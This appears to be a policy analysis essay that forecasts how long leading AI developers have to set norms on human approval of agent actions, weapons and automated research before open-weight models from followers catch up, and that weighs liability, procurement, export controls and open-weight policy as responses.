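4. Forecast the forward lag, with a range, from completed cases and trend lines.
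5. Add the product time, then subtract the delay and the norm time.

Checking what existing models can do can immediately show whether any window remains. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the leaders in cyber capabilities, but Epoch AI reported in October that it had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. The window for a norm reserving this skill for vetted defenders would therefore already be closed.

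### The Mythos Preview calculation

Suppose the leaders had wanted to require a person's approval before any agent as capable as Claude Mythos Preview changes a live system. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's staff got an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, so the head start was 42 days, or 1.4 months.

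In July, scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview 11 months after the announcement. The two-month product time is an assumption. It is about the longest an ordinary firm should need to put a new model into an agent it already runs.

window = 1.4 + 11.0 + 2.0 = 14.4 months

On this forecast, the window closes on about 7 May 2027. If the leaders had started work on the rule on 7 April 2026, after a delay of 1.4 months, they would have had about 13 months left to establish it. The White House accord took 4 months, California's SB 53 took 12 and the EU's oversight duty took 40. At the same pace, an agreement like the accord would be finished 9 months before the window closes, a law like SB 53 one month before, and a duty like the EU's 27 months after.

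One month of slack is too little to rely on, because the forecast's 90% band for the forward lag ran from 8.7 to 14.4 months. Over that range, the slack for the 12-month law runs from −1.3 to 4.4 months.

### Testing the July forecast

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. The model scored 337 on the index that Raschka uses, above Claude Fable 5, whose score lies between 323 and 337. Fable 5 is the nearest public equivalent of Mythos Preview, so a follower had reached roughly Mythos Preview's level within 211 days (6.9 months) of its announcement, rather than 11 months. Another open model could have passed Fable 5 slightly earlier, so 6.9 months is an upper limit on this index.

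| | July forecast | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Head start | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Forward lag | 11.0 | 6.9 |
| Product time (assumed) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **Window** | **14.4** | **10.3** |
| Delay | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| **Slack, 4-month norm** | **9.0** | **4.9** |
| **Slack, 12-month norm** | **1.0** | **−3.1** |
| **Slack, 40-month norm** | **−27.0** | **−31.1** |

With the new figures, the window ends in early January 2027 instead of May 2027. A law that takes 12 months to put in place would now be three months late, but an agreement that takes four months would still be in time.

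Even the two months of product time may be an overestimate. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) describes sending requests to the model on 23 October, at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone with an agent that accepts other developers' models could have switched that day. For them the window lasted 7.9 months, and an agreement that took four months to reach, starting on 7 April, would have been in force for the last two and a half.

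The forecast was too long partly because it followed the trend of the Chinese frontier as a whole. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave 8.6 and 8.8 months, and the 90% interval for Moonshot began on 7 November, three days after Moonshot published the weights. The window ends when the first follower catches up, so the forecast should be for the fastest follower. With two followers, the first may also catch up sooner than either trend suggests. If each has an even chance of catching up within nine months, and their chances are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one will.

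K3.1 Pro may also have beaten the trend because it didn't need a new base model. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further post-trained version of Kimi K3, which was only three months old.

### Comparing two indexes

The forecast used Epoch's ECI, but the test used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate, which is also how Epoch builds the ECI. However, the two indices use different sets of benchmarks, and their units are arbitrary. Epoch, for example, set its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A Progress Index score of 337 alone therefore doesn't show whether K3.1 Pro has reached 161 on the ECI.

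Converting scores from one index to another is imprecise. In July, scaling01 fitted a formula that converts scores on the older Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index into ECI scores. The formula gave Kimi K3 a score of 158.3, but when the first benchmark results arrived, the score calculated directly from them was 155.5. At Moonshot's pace of 13.8 points a year, an error of 2.8 points moves a forecast by 2.4 months.

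Ranking two models on the same index is safer, and the test relies on two such comparisons. K3.1 Pro is above Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and Fable 5 is level with Mythos Preview on the ECI, at about 161 each. The second comparison is weaker because both scores are uncertain by several points. Anthropic (2026) also describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model, so Fable 5 can't be assumed to be Mythos Preview under another name.

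This shared origin makes AISI's cyber tests more useful. K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on them, so two separate measures, one general and one for cyber, put K3.1 Pro at or above the level of the same underlying model.

There is also evidence that K3.1 Pro has not fully caught up. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on 60 difficult engineering tasks that require them to choose a design, notice hidden risks and recognize when working code is still the wrong thing to release. K3.1 Pro scored 16.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 32.2%, although the two are about level on the Progress Index. Luck could also explain part of the apparent catch-up, since the first model to pass a given score is often one that did unusually well on the tests, an effect that *How far behind are open models?* calls a winner's curse.

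Kimi K3 looked about two months closer to the leaders on the Progress Index than on the ECI. If the same is true of K3.1 Pro, the forward lag for Mythos Preview was closer to nine months than seven on the scale scaling01 used. So the July forecast was probably two to four months too long.

Scores from different versions of an index can be even more misleading. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index in July, and the stronger K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* records that the company replaced several of the index's tests and changed their weights in September.

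### Applying the procedure to the three norms

The table starts the work on each norm on 5 December 2026 and shows the slack, in months, for each norm time.

| Norm | Window left, in months | 4-month norm | 12-month norm | 40-month norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, office work | Closed 2.3 months ago | −6.3 | −14.3 | −42.3 |
| Approval, hardest engineering work | About 8 | 4 | −4 | −32 |
| Weapons | Closed, or up to about 19 | Up to 15 | Up to 7 | −21 or less |
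| Research | Unknown; 2.2 to 12.9 in scenarios | −1.8 to 8.9 | −9.8 to 0.9 | −37.8 to −27.1 |

**It is too late to set the approval norm for office work.** In July, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported results on AA-Briefcase, a private test of realistic office projects that gives models chess-style ratings by comparing their work. Fable 5 scored 1,574 and Kimi K3 scored 1,543, a gap equivalent to judges preferring Fable 5's work about 54% of the time. Every other model scored lower than K3, including some that businesses were already paying for. K3's weights came out on 27 July, so with two months of product time, the window closed in late September. K3 cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task, but a buyer who wanted to avoid approvals could use it.

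**There is still time to set the approval norm for the hardest engineering work.** Surge AI's results suggest that buyers can't yet get the leaders' quality from a downloadable model. Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model on Raschka's scale, had been out for about a month by 5 December. With a forward lag of seven months and two months of product time, about eight months remain. That is enough time for an agreement among the leaders but not for a law. The estimate could be far too long, because K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index after only 64 days. If Moonshot matched Fable 5.2 as quickly on engineering work, about three months would remain, which is too short even for an agreement that takes four months.

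For the weapons norm, the leaders' advantage in language models may not matter. If existing downloadable models can recognize targets well enough, the software part of the window has closed. If a weapon needs the best visual reasoning, followers are still fairly close. Epoch found open models about seven months behind on a test that asks models about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. If followers stay that far behind and an army needs another year to build and test the weapon, the window would be 19 months. An agreement within four months would be in time, but governments have already discussed this norm for nine years, so the last column is the most realistic.

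**The window for the research norm cannot be estimated**, because nobody knows whether it has opened. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is AI that compresses two years of progress into one. In April the company concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet this threshold, but did so "with less confidence than for any prior model". By October METR thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though not only because of AI. The leading developers may therefore have already crossed the threshold, or may still be some way from it.

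The forward lag is just as uncertain, since automated research would change the speed of both leaders and followers. The scenarios for 2027 gave waits from 2.2 to 12.9 months. The calculation doesn't include time to release a product, because a developer can use its own research agent without selling it. If the window opened on the day work on an agreement or law began, an agreement that took four months might be in time, a law that took 12 months probably wouldn't be, and a law that took 40 months would be at least two years late.

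### Which input changes the answer most

The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time in the Mythos Preview case after the test, which has a four-month norm and 4.9 months of slack.

| Input | Low | High | Slack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm time | 4 | 40 | 4.9 to −31.1 | 36 |
| Forward lag | 2.1 | 14.4 | 0.1 to 12.4 | 12.3 |
| Head start | 0 | 7.2 | 3.5 to 10.7 | 7.2 |
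| Delay | 0 | 6.7 | 6.3 to −0.4 | 6.7 |
| Product time | 0 | 2 | 2.9 to 4.9 | 2 |

The low value for the forward lag is the 64 days for Fable 5.1, and the high value is the top of the July band. The longest head start is the 218 days that OpenAI kept GPT-4 unreleased after training it. The longest delay, from Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview to Amodei's mid-September essay on pacing the frontier, would alone have used up all the slack.

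Norm time has by far the largest effect, and it is also the input that leaders and governments can change most. Choosing an agreement that takes four months over a law that takes 12 saves eight months, which is longer than the whole forward lag for Mythos Preview after the test. Better forecasts of the lag would help most when choosing between norms that take a similar time to set.

The forecast depends more on the leader's score than on the follower's speed. Kimi K3 scored 155.5 in July, so Moonshot needed another 5.5 points to reach Mythos Preview's estimated 161. That takes 4.8 months at Moonshot's pace and 4.1 at Z.ai's, a difference of three weeks. But Mythos Preview's score could be anywhere from 158 to 166, and those eight points take seven months at Moonshot's pace. They also represent a large difference in ability, because when Epoch launched the ECI, a five-point gain roughly corresponded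 to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Eight points would correspond to about a threefold increase.

### Common errors

1. **Using the backward lag as a forecast.** Epoch AI found an average backward lag of four months in early 2026. Anyone who used that figure for Mythos Preview would have expected a match in early August, three months before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. A completed case can cause the same confusion. DeepSeek's R1 passed one test score 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview did. For planning a norm, that is the forward lag for September 2024, when OpenAI released its model, and it doesn't show how long followers would need to match the leaders of January 2025.

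2. **Counting from the public release.** For Mythos Preview, starting the clock at the release of Fable 5 would leave out about three and a half months of internal use. The opposite mistake is to add those months to the window and forget to subtract the delay if nobody worked on the norm during them.

3. **Treating an average as a minimum.** K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out. The lag also varies by field and over time. AISI put the cyber gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Leaders who need to be sure of finishing in time should plan with the shortest plausible lag for the work in question.

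4. **Ignoring peers.** OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI gives it a score of 161.3. No model since GPT-4 has led the ECI for much more than three months. A window of 10 months for the leaders as a group is therefore only about two weeks from the announcement for Anthropic alone, unless OpenAI keeps to the same norm.

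## Ways to make a norm outlast the lead

In the Mythos Preview case, a law that took 12 months would have arrived about three months after customers had an alternative. Governments and leading developers could try to find those three months, by slowing the followers or by agreeing faster. They could also write a norm that still works when buyers can get an equally capable agent elsewhere. The options change different parts of the calculation:

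| Option | What it changes | Does it still work once followers catch up? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability, insurance and rules for firms that use agents | The damage the buyer pays for (d) | Yes |
| Public procurement and disclosure | Which agents some buyers will accept | Yes, for those buyers |
| Limits on releasing or hosting weights | When a follower's product reaches buyers | Only where the limits apply |
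| Chip controls and measures against distillation | The forward lag | No |
| Agreement with followers | How many rivals stay outside the norm | Yes, if every capable follower joins |
| Better defences | The total damage an unsupervised agent can do | Yes |

### Making users pay for the damage

An online shop that runs a downloaded model may have no contract with any AI developer, but it has an address, customers and a bank account. A rule that binds the shop applies to whatever agent it runs.

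In the earlier break-point example, a buyer who has to pay the full 200 for a failure gains more from either supervised agent than from either unsupervised one. The buyer might still switch from the leader to a cheaper follower but would keep the reviewer, so the norm would no longer depend on the lead.

Courts can already hold companies liable for some of the harm their AI systems cause. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied non-commercially, but a firm that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for that product. The directive covers injury and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses, which are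 what most office agents would cause.

Liability changes a firm's choice only if the firm expects to pay. With no norm among the leaders, the buyer in the example pays for supervision only if a failure would cost it more than 125. If courts award the full 200 but only half the victims sue, the buyer expects a failure to cost it 100, so it drops the reviewer. A small firm with 50 in assets would do the same, because it can't lose more than it has.

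Compulsory insurance would give the small firm a financial reason to supervise its agent. To cover damage of 200, an insurer would have to charge at least 40 per task for the leader's unsupervised agent, which fails 20% of the time, and 8 for the supervised one. The buyer would save 32 on the premium by spending 20 on oversight. But the insurer would need logs to check whether somebody really reviews the work, and failure rates for agents that change every few months.

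Liability also lets the firm choose how to prevent harm. In Anthropic's test, an automatic check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, so a firm worried only about damages would choose the automatic check. That may well prevent more accidents, but it doesn't keep a human in charge. Where a human decision matters for its own sake, as in hiring or credit, a regulator has to require one. The EU's AI Act does this for high-risk uses, and Article 26 requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The drawbacks are that legislation is slow and puts reviewers in some places where they add little.

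Liability and sector rules suit the approval norm, which is mostly about ordinary businesses. They do very little for the weapons norm or for limits on hacking skills, because armies are rarely held liable for their mistakes and these rules don't deter criminal groups.

### Public procurement

A government can require an approval step in its contracts without passing a law. The US defence department has shown how quickly a large buyer can change suppliers' terms. It had agreements with eight companies 67 days after xAI accepted its terms, which is much less time than any estimate of the window. But the department used that power to weaken a norm, and a norm that relies on procurement lasts only as long as the buyer wants it.

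Government procurement covers only part of the market, and a supplier can sell a supervised product to the government and an unsupervised one to everyone else. The government could still help other buyers by paying for the first version of a good approval system.

In November two committees of the House of Representatives recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees also want an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product.

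Such a list would help enforce any norm, because models are hard to trace. According to the joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products. Spending records don't help much. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash had paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they used. Airbnb's models handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and it estimated that replacing one of the models would take six months.

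### Restricting the release or hosting of weights

A government can require tests or a licence before a developer publishes a model's weights. It can also regulate the companies that host the weights, or forbid firms from using certain models. Each of these measures extends the time leading developers have to set norms for buyers who obey the rules.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. He contrasts this loss of control with Anthropic's case. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. An order to Moonshot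 or Z.ai couldn't switch off the copies of their models already on other people's machines.

Norms are easier to enforce through hosting than through downloading, because few firms own enough hardware to run the largest models themselves. A host can check who its customers are and refuse some requests. But it would have trouble enforcing an approval norm, because the approval step runs in the customer's harness and the host sees only the model's input and output text. Customers could also move to a host in another country.

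The gain from banning Chinese models would be modest. On 3 December the best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 84 days further behind the leaders than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A ban that every American buyer obeyed would have added at most 84 days to the lag in the United States and nothing elsewhere. That would extend the roughly eight months that remain for the hardest engineering work to about 11 months, which is still too short for a law like California's SB 53.

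The case for restriction is stronger for dangerous skills than for everyday agents. The House committees wrote that someone could strip the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model for a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cited press reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in the autumn had used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Governments could require a licence before publication only for models that test above a set level of hacking skill, which would leave most open models unrestricted. But this rule would need Chinese cooperation, since China's developers publish the models most likely to reach that level.

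### The American debate from July to December 2026

For a year before the public argument began, parts of the Trump administration had wanted to restrict Chinese models. Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, summarizes an Axios report that the Commerce Department circulated draft rules in the summer of 2025 that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models. Officials who feared the rules would hurt innovation blocked them. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and Cooper (2026), in *CNBC*, reported that the government wanted to limit companies' use of Chinese AI. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the following week.

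| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Axios reports that the administration could move to ban the most advanced Chinese models |
| 24 July | Nvidia and 24 other companies publish a letter against restrictions |
| 4 August | The White House shows AI companies a testing framework that leaves out American open-weight models |
| 13 August | News reports say the White House is preparing to include open models that reach the frontier |
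| 28 August | The White House is reportedly still considering a ban |
| 16 November | The administration has issued new rules on remote access to advanced chips |
| 18 November | Reuters reports a proposal to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models |
| 20 November | The two House committees publish their report |
| 2 December | A software trade group asks lawmakers to preserve access to open weights |

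U.S. officials had several options short of the proposed ban on Chinese AI. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes a plan to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist, which it says would "effectively block American access" to their technology without a licence. That seems to overstate the effect of a listing, which mainly restricts what others may supply to the listed company. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, was already on the list, and Americans could still download its models. One of Axios' sources expected something "slower and more durable" than a ban, made up of procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure on American users.

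The letter of 24 July warned against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Its main argument, according to Chow (2026), *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, was that restrictions would undermine competition and drive more users to Chinese systems. That is a good argument against limits on open weights in general, but a weaker one against a ban on Chinese models alone. The signatories also had their own interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, noted that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. OpenAI signed later, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, so the leaders did not take a common position.

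In June President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary framework for government testing of certain models for up to 30 days before release. Xinhua (2026) reported the details that companies learned on 4 August in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*. The framework covered closed American models with the most advanced hacking skills, probably those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It exempted American open-weight models, though the government might review them later if their capabilities jumped. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

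The American testing scheme exempted open models, which nobody can recall once they are released, while covering closed models, which their developers can switch off. The exemption made some sense in August, when the best American open models were well behind the frontier. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. No official text has confirmed the change. Even if it went ahead, a voluntary American scheme would be unlikely to test Moonshot's models before release.

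The Trump administration has considered requiring companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post (*Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). Officials hoped to discourage the practice without restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb replied that it runs "overwhelmingly" on American models and uses a few Chinese ones only through approved American providers.

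To support an autonomy norm, this proposal would make companies disclose the wrong information. A firm whose agent waits for a person's approval before every refund would have to disclose that the agent is built on Qwen, while a firm whose agent pays refunds unsupervised would have nothing to disclose if it used an American model. A rule requiring companies to state which actions their agents take without approval would be just as cheap and would give customers and insurers information they could use.

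*US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported on 28 August that a ban was still under consideration, so it was premature for Mozilla's chief technology officer to write in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". No ban followed, however, and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had not listed any developer over distillation.

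In early December, American firms can still legally download, host and use Chinese open models. The testing framework is voluntary and unpublished, and the House committees' 12 recommendations are not binding. Reuters could not establish whether the disclosure idea was gaining support. Lobbying to preserve access to open models also continues. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance stressed lower costs across many industries.

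The debate was entirely about where models come from and how well they hack. No proposal would have required a person to approve what an agent does, so even a complete ban on Chinese models would have left Americans free to run Ergo unsupervised. The committees' first group of recommendations was to build an American alternative. If that succeeded, it would also shorten the time leaders have to set norms, because buyers would get a better downloadable model sooner.

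### The case for open weights

Any limit on open weights has to be weighed against what people would lose. Businesses notice the privacy benefit first, because a hospital or bank can run a downloaded model on its own servers and send no data to the developer. Even the House committees accepted that running Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China.

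Researchers also need model weights. AISI uses them in its safety work, some of which can't be done through a developer's interface. Other people use weights to build things that no leading developer would find profitable. Mozilla's examples include speech models for te reo Māori, trained on recordings that stay with the communities that provided them, and a phone app that diagnoses disease in cassava leaves offline.

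Open weights also protect users from sudden decisions by others. When Anthropic switched off two models in June, customers who had done nothing wrong lost access to them. A firm running downloaded weights would have been unaffected. For a hospital, that resilience may justify using a model several months behind the leading ones.

Competition is harder to assess, because low prices help buyers but also increase the pressure to drop oversight. But a downloadable model can be supervised as easily as any other. A firm's engineer can require human approval before Kimi K3.1 Pro acts, so the firm gets the lower price and keeps the oversight. This is a strong reason to prefer rules about how firms use agents over rules about which models they may have.

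In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) concludes instead that the United States should make safer open models a national priority so that users choose them over Chinese ones. This could raise the standard of the models people download by default, but it would not stop anyone who wants to remove the safeguards.

### Slowing the followers down

Chip controls and measures against distillation lengthen the forward lag. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a follower with half the training compute reaches a given capability about 4.6 months later. That delay would turn the 12-month law's 3.1-month deficit into a 1.5-month surplus.

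The real gain would probably be smaller, because followers copy methods as well as buying chips, and Chinese developers learned to use less compute during past shortages. They have also rented computing power they could not buy. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes the November rules, which restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers. The rules can't affect models that followers have already trained, so any extra delay would show up only in later releases.

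Anthropic introduced its own measures against distillation in October. Zhou describes one called "preserved thinking", which stops users from altering a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. It presumably also stops developers from editing histories for harmless reasons. Nobody has published an estimate of how much time such measures add to the lead. Distillers can still collect ordinary answers, so it would be unwise to plan on more than a few weeks.

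Slowing China down with export controls may also make it less willing to sign an agreement. Supporters of the controls can answer that China has little reason to negotiate while it is catching up anyway, and that the United States could offer to relax some of them in return for rules it can verify. Either side could be right, but a longer lag helps only if someone uses the extra months to establish a norm.

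### Bringing followers into the agreement

For a norm to outlast the lead, every capable follower has to join it, because a single one outside it is enough to end the window. Suppose six followers could each publish a good enough model, and each independently has an 80% chance of joining. The chance that all six join is 0.8^6, or 26%. If three governments decide for them instead, each with the same 80% chance of joining, the chance that all six are covered rises to 0.8^3, or 51%.

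The White House accord already includes several companies that publish weights, such as Meta. Amazon, which publishes Ergo, did not sign. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, which could bring in other American followers.

Chinese developers matter more, and China's government has more influence over them than any foreign agreement would. The State Council first put an AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, but the law is still only planned. China's existing rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't bind a firm in Ohio that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro. To support an autonomy norm, the new law would have to require approval steps in the agents that Chinese companies host, such as Kimi Claw, or set conditions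 that a model must meet before its developer publishes the weights, or both.

If China restricted the release of its own models, that would have much more effect abroad than a US ban on them, but it would conflict with Chinese policy. The House committees quote a State Council directive to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", though they also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did so, the lag for downloadable models would roughly double.

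An agreement with China would be hard to verify and would not cover model weights already published. A modest start would be a shared test for dangerous skills, run before a model's weights are published. Both governments can see the benefit of such a test, and each could check the other's compliance by testing the weights after release. The test would not keep a human in charge of ordinary agents, so the approval norm would still need rules for users.

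### Preparing defences

Leading developers and governments could also accept that followers will catch up, and use the months before then to prepare. AISI describes the gap in cyber skills as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models, and the vetted users of Mythos Preview treated it that way. Rivals don't have to agree on anything for this to work, and the flaws that defenders fix will stay fixed no matter who releases a model later.

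This kind of planning depends more on what followers' models can do than on how they rank. In a June report, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argued for judging Chinese systems in absolute terms, not only by how far behind they are. A hospital's defences, for example, have to withstand attacks a downloadable model can carry out, even if a better closed model exists.

Some defences let the other party to a transaction restore a human decision. A bank can require a customer to confirm a large transfer in person, whatever agent requested it. United Airlines decided in November to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats, according to The Record. A website can enforce such a block without knowing which model an agent runs on, but it has to recognise the agent first, and it will turn away some customers who use agents responsibly.

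Better defences can weaken the approval norm. If the shop keeps good backups, the damage from a failure might fall from 200 to 50. At 50, the leader's unsupervised agent is worth 55 to the shop and the supervised one 43, so the shop drops the reviewer. This is a good result for someone worried about accidents, but not for someone who shares the concern of Kulveit and colleagues that people will gradually lose influence, because better defences reduce the losses that come from leaving people out.

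### Who would control the controllers

A group strong enough to enforce a norm on everyone can also use it to keep rivals out. The break-point example shows how much the leaders could gain from this when a buyer would lose 50 from a failure. If the law requires supervision of every agent, the leader's agent is worth 43 to that buyer and the follower's is worth 41, so the leader can raise its price by only 2 before the buyer switches. If the law instead bans the follower's model and the leaders don't undercut one another, they could raise the price by up to 43 before the buyer stopped using agents. Either law keeps a person in charge only if somebody enforces supervision, but the leaders profit from the ban even without that enforcement.

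The danger is also political. In 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to two models by letter and tried to punish a supplier for refusing some military uses. If all capable AI ran on the servers of three companies, a government that controlled those companies could decide who may use it and for what. Downloadable models limit that power, so people who distrust their government have good reason to value them.

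These concerns count against some norms much more than others. A rule that a person must approve payments above a certain size can apply equally to Anthropic, Moonshot and a hobbyist, and any of them can comply. The rule would be harder to abuse if it had an open standard for the approval step, an enforcer independent of the leaders, and an expiry date that forces legislators to reconsider it. Leaders who support such a rule would have to follow it themselves, including in products where they have already stopped asking for approval.

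Limits on dangerous skills can't be neutral in the same way, because their purpose is to give some people access and refuse others. Anthropic chose which defenders got access to Mythos Preview, and a volunteer maintaining a widely used program had no right to be included or to appeal. A public body with published criteria could make fairer choices, but it would take time to set up, and Z.ai published a model with many of Mythos Preview's skills within five months.
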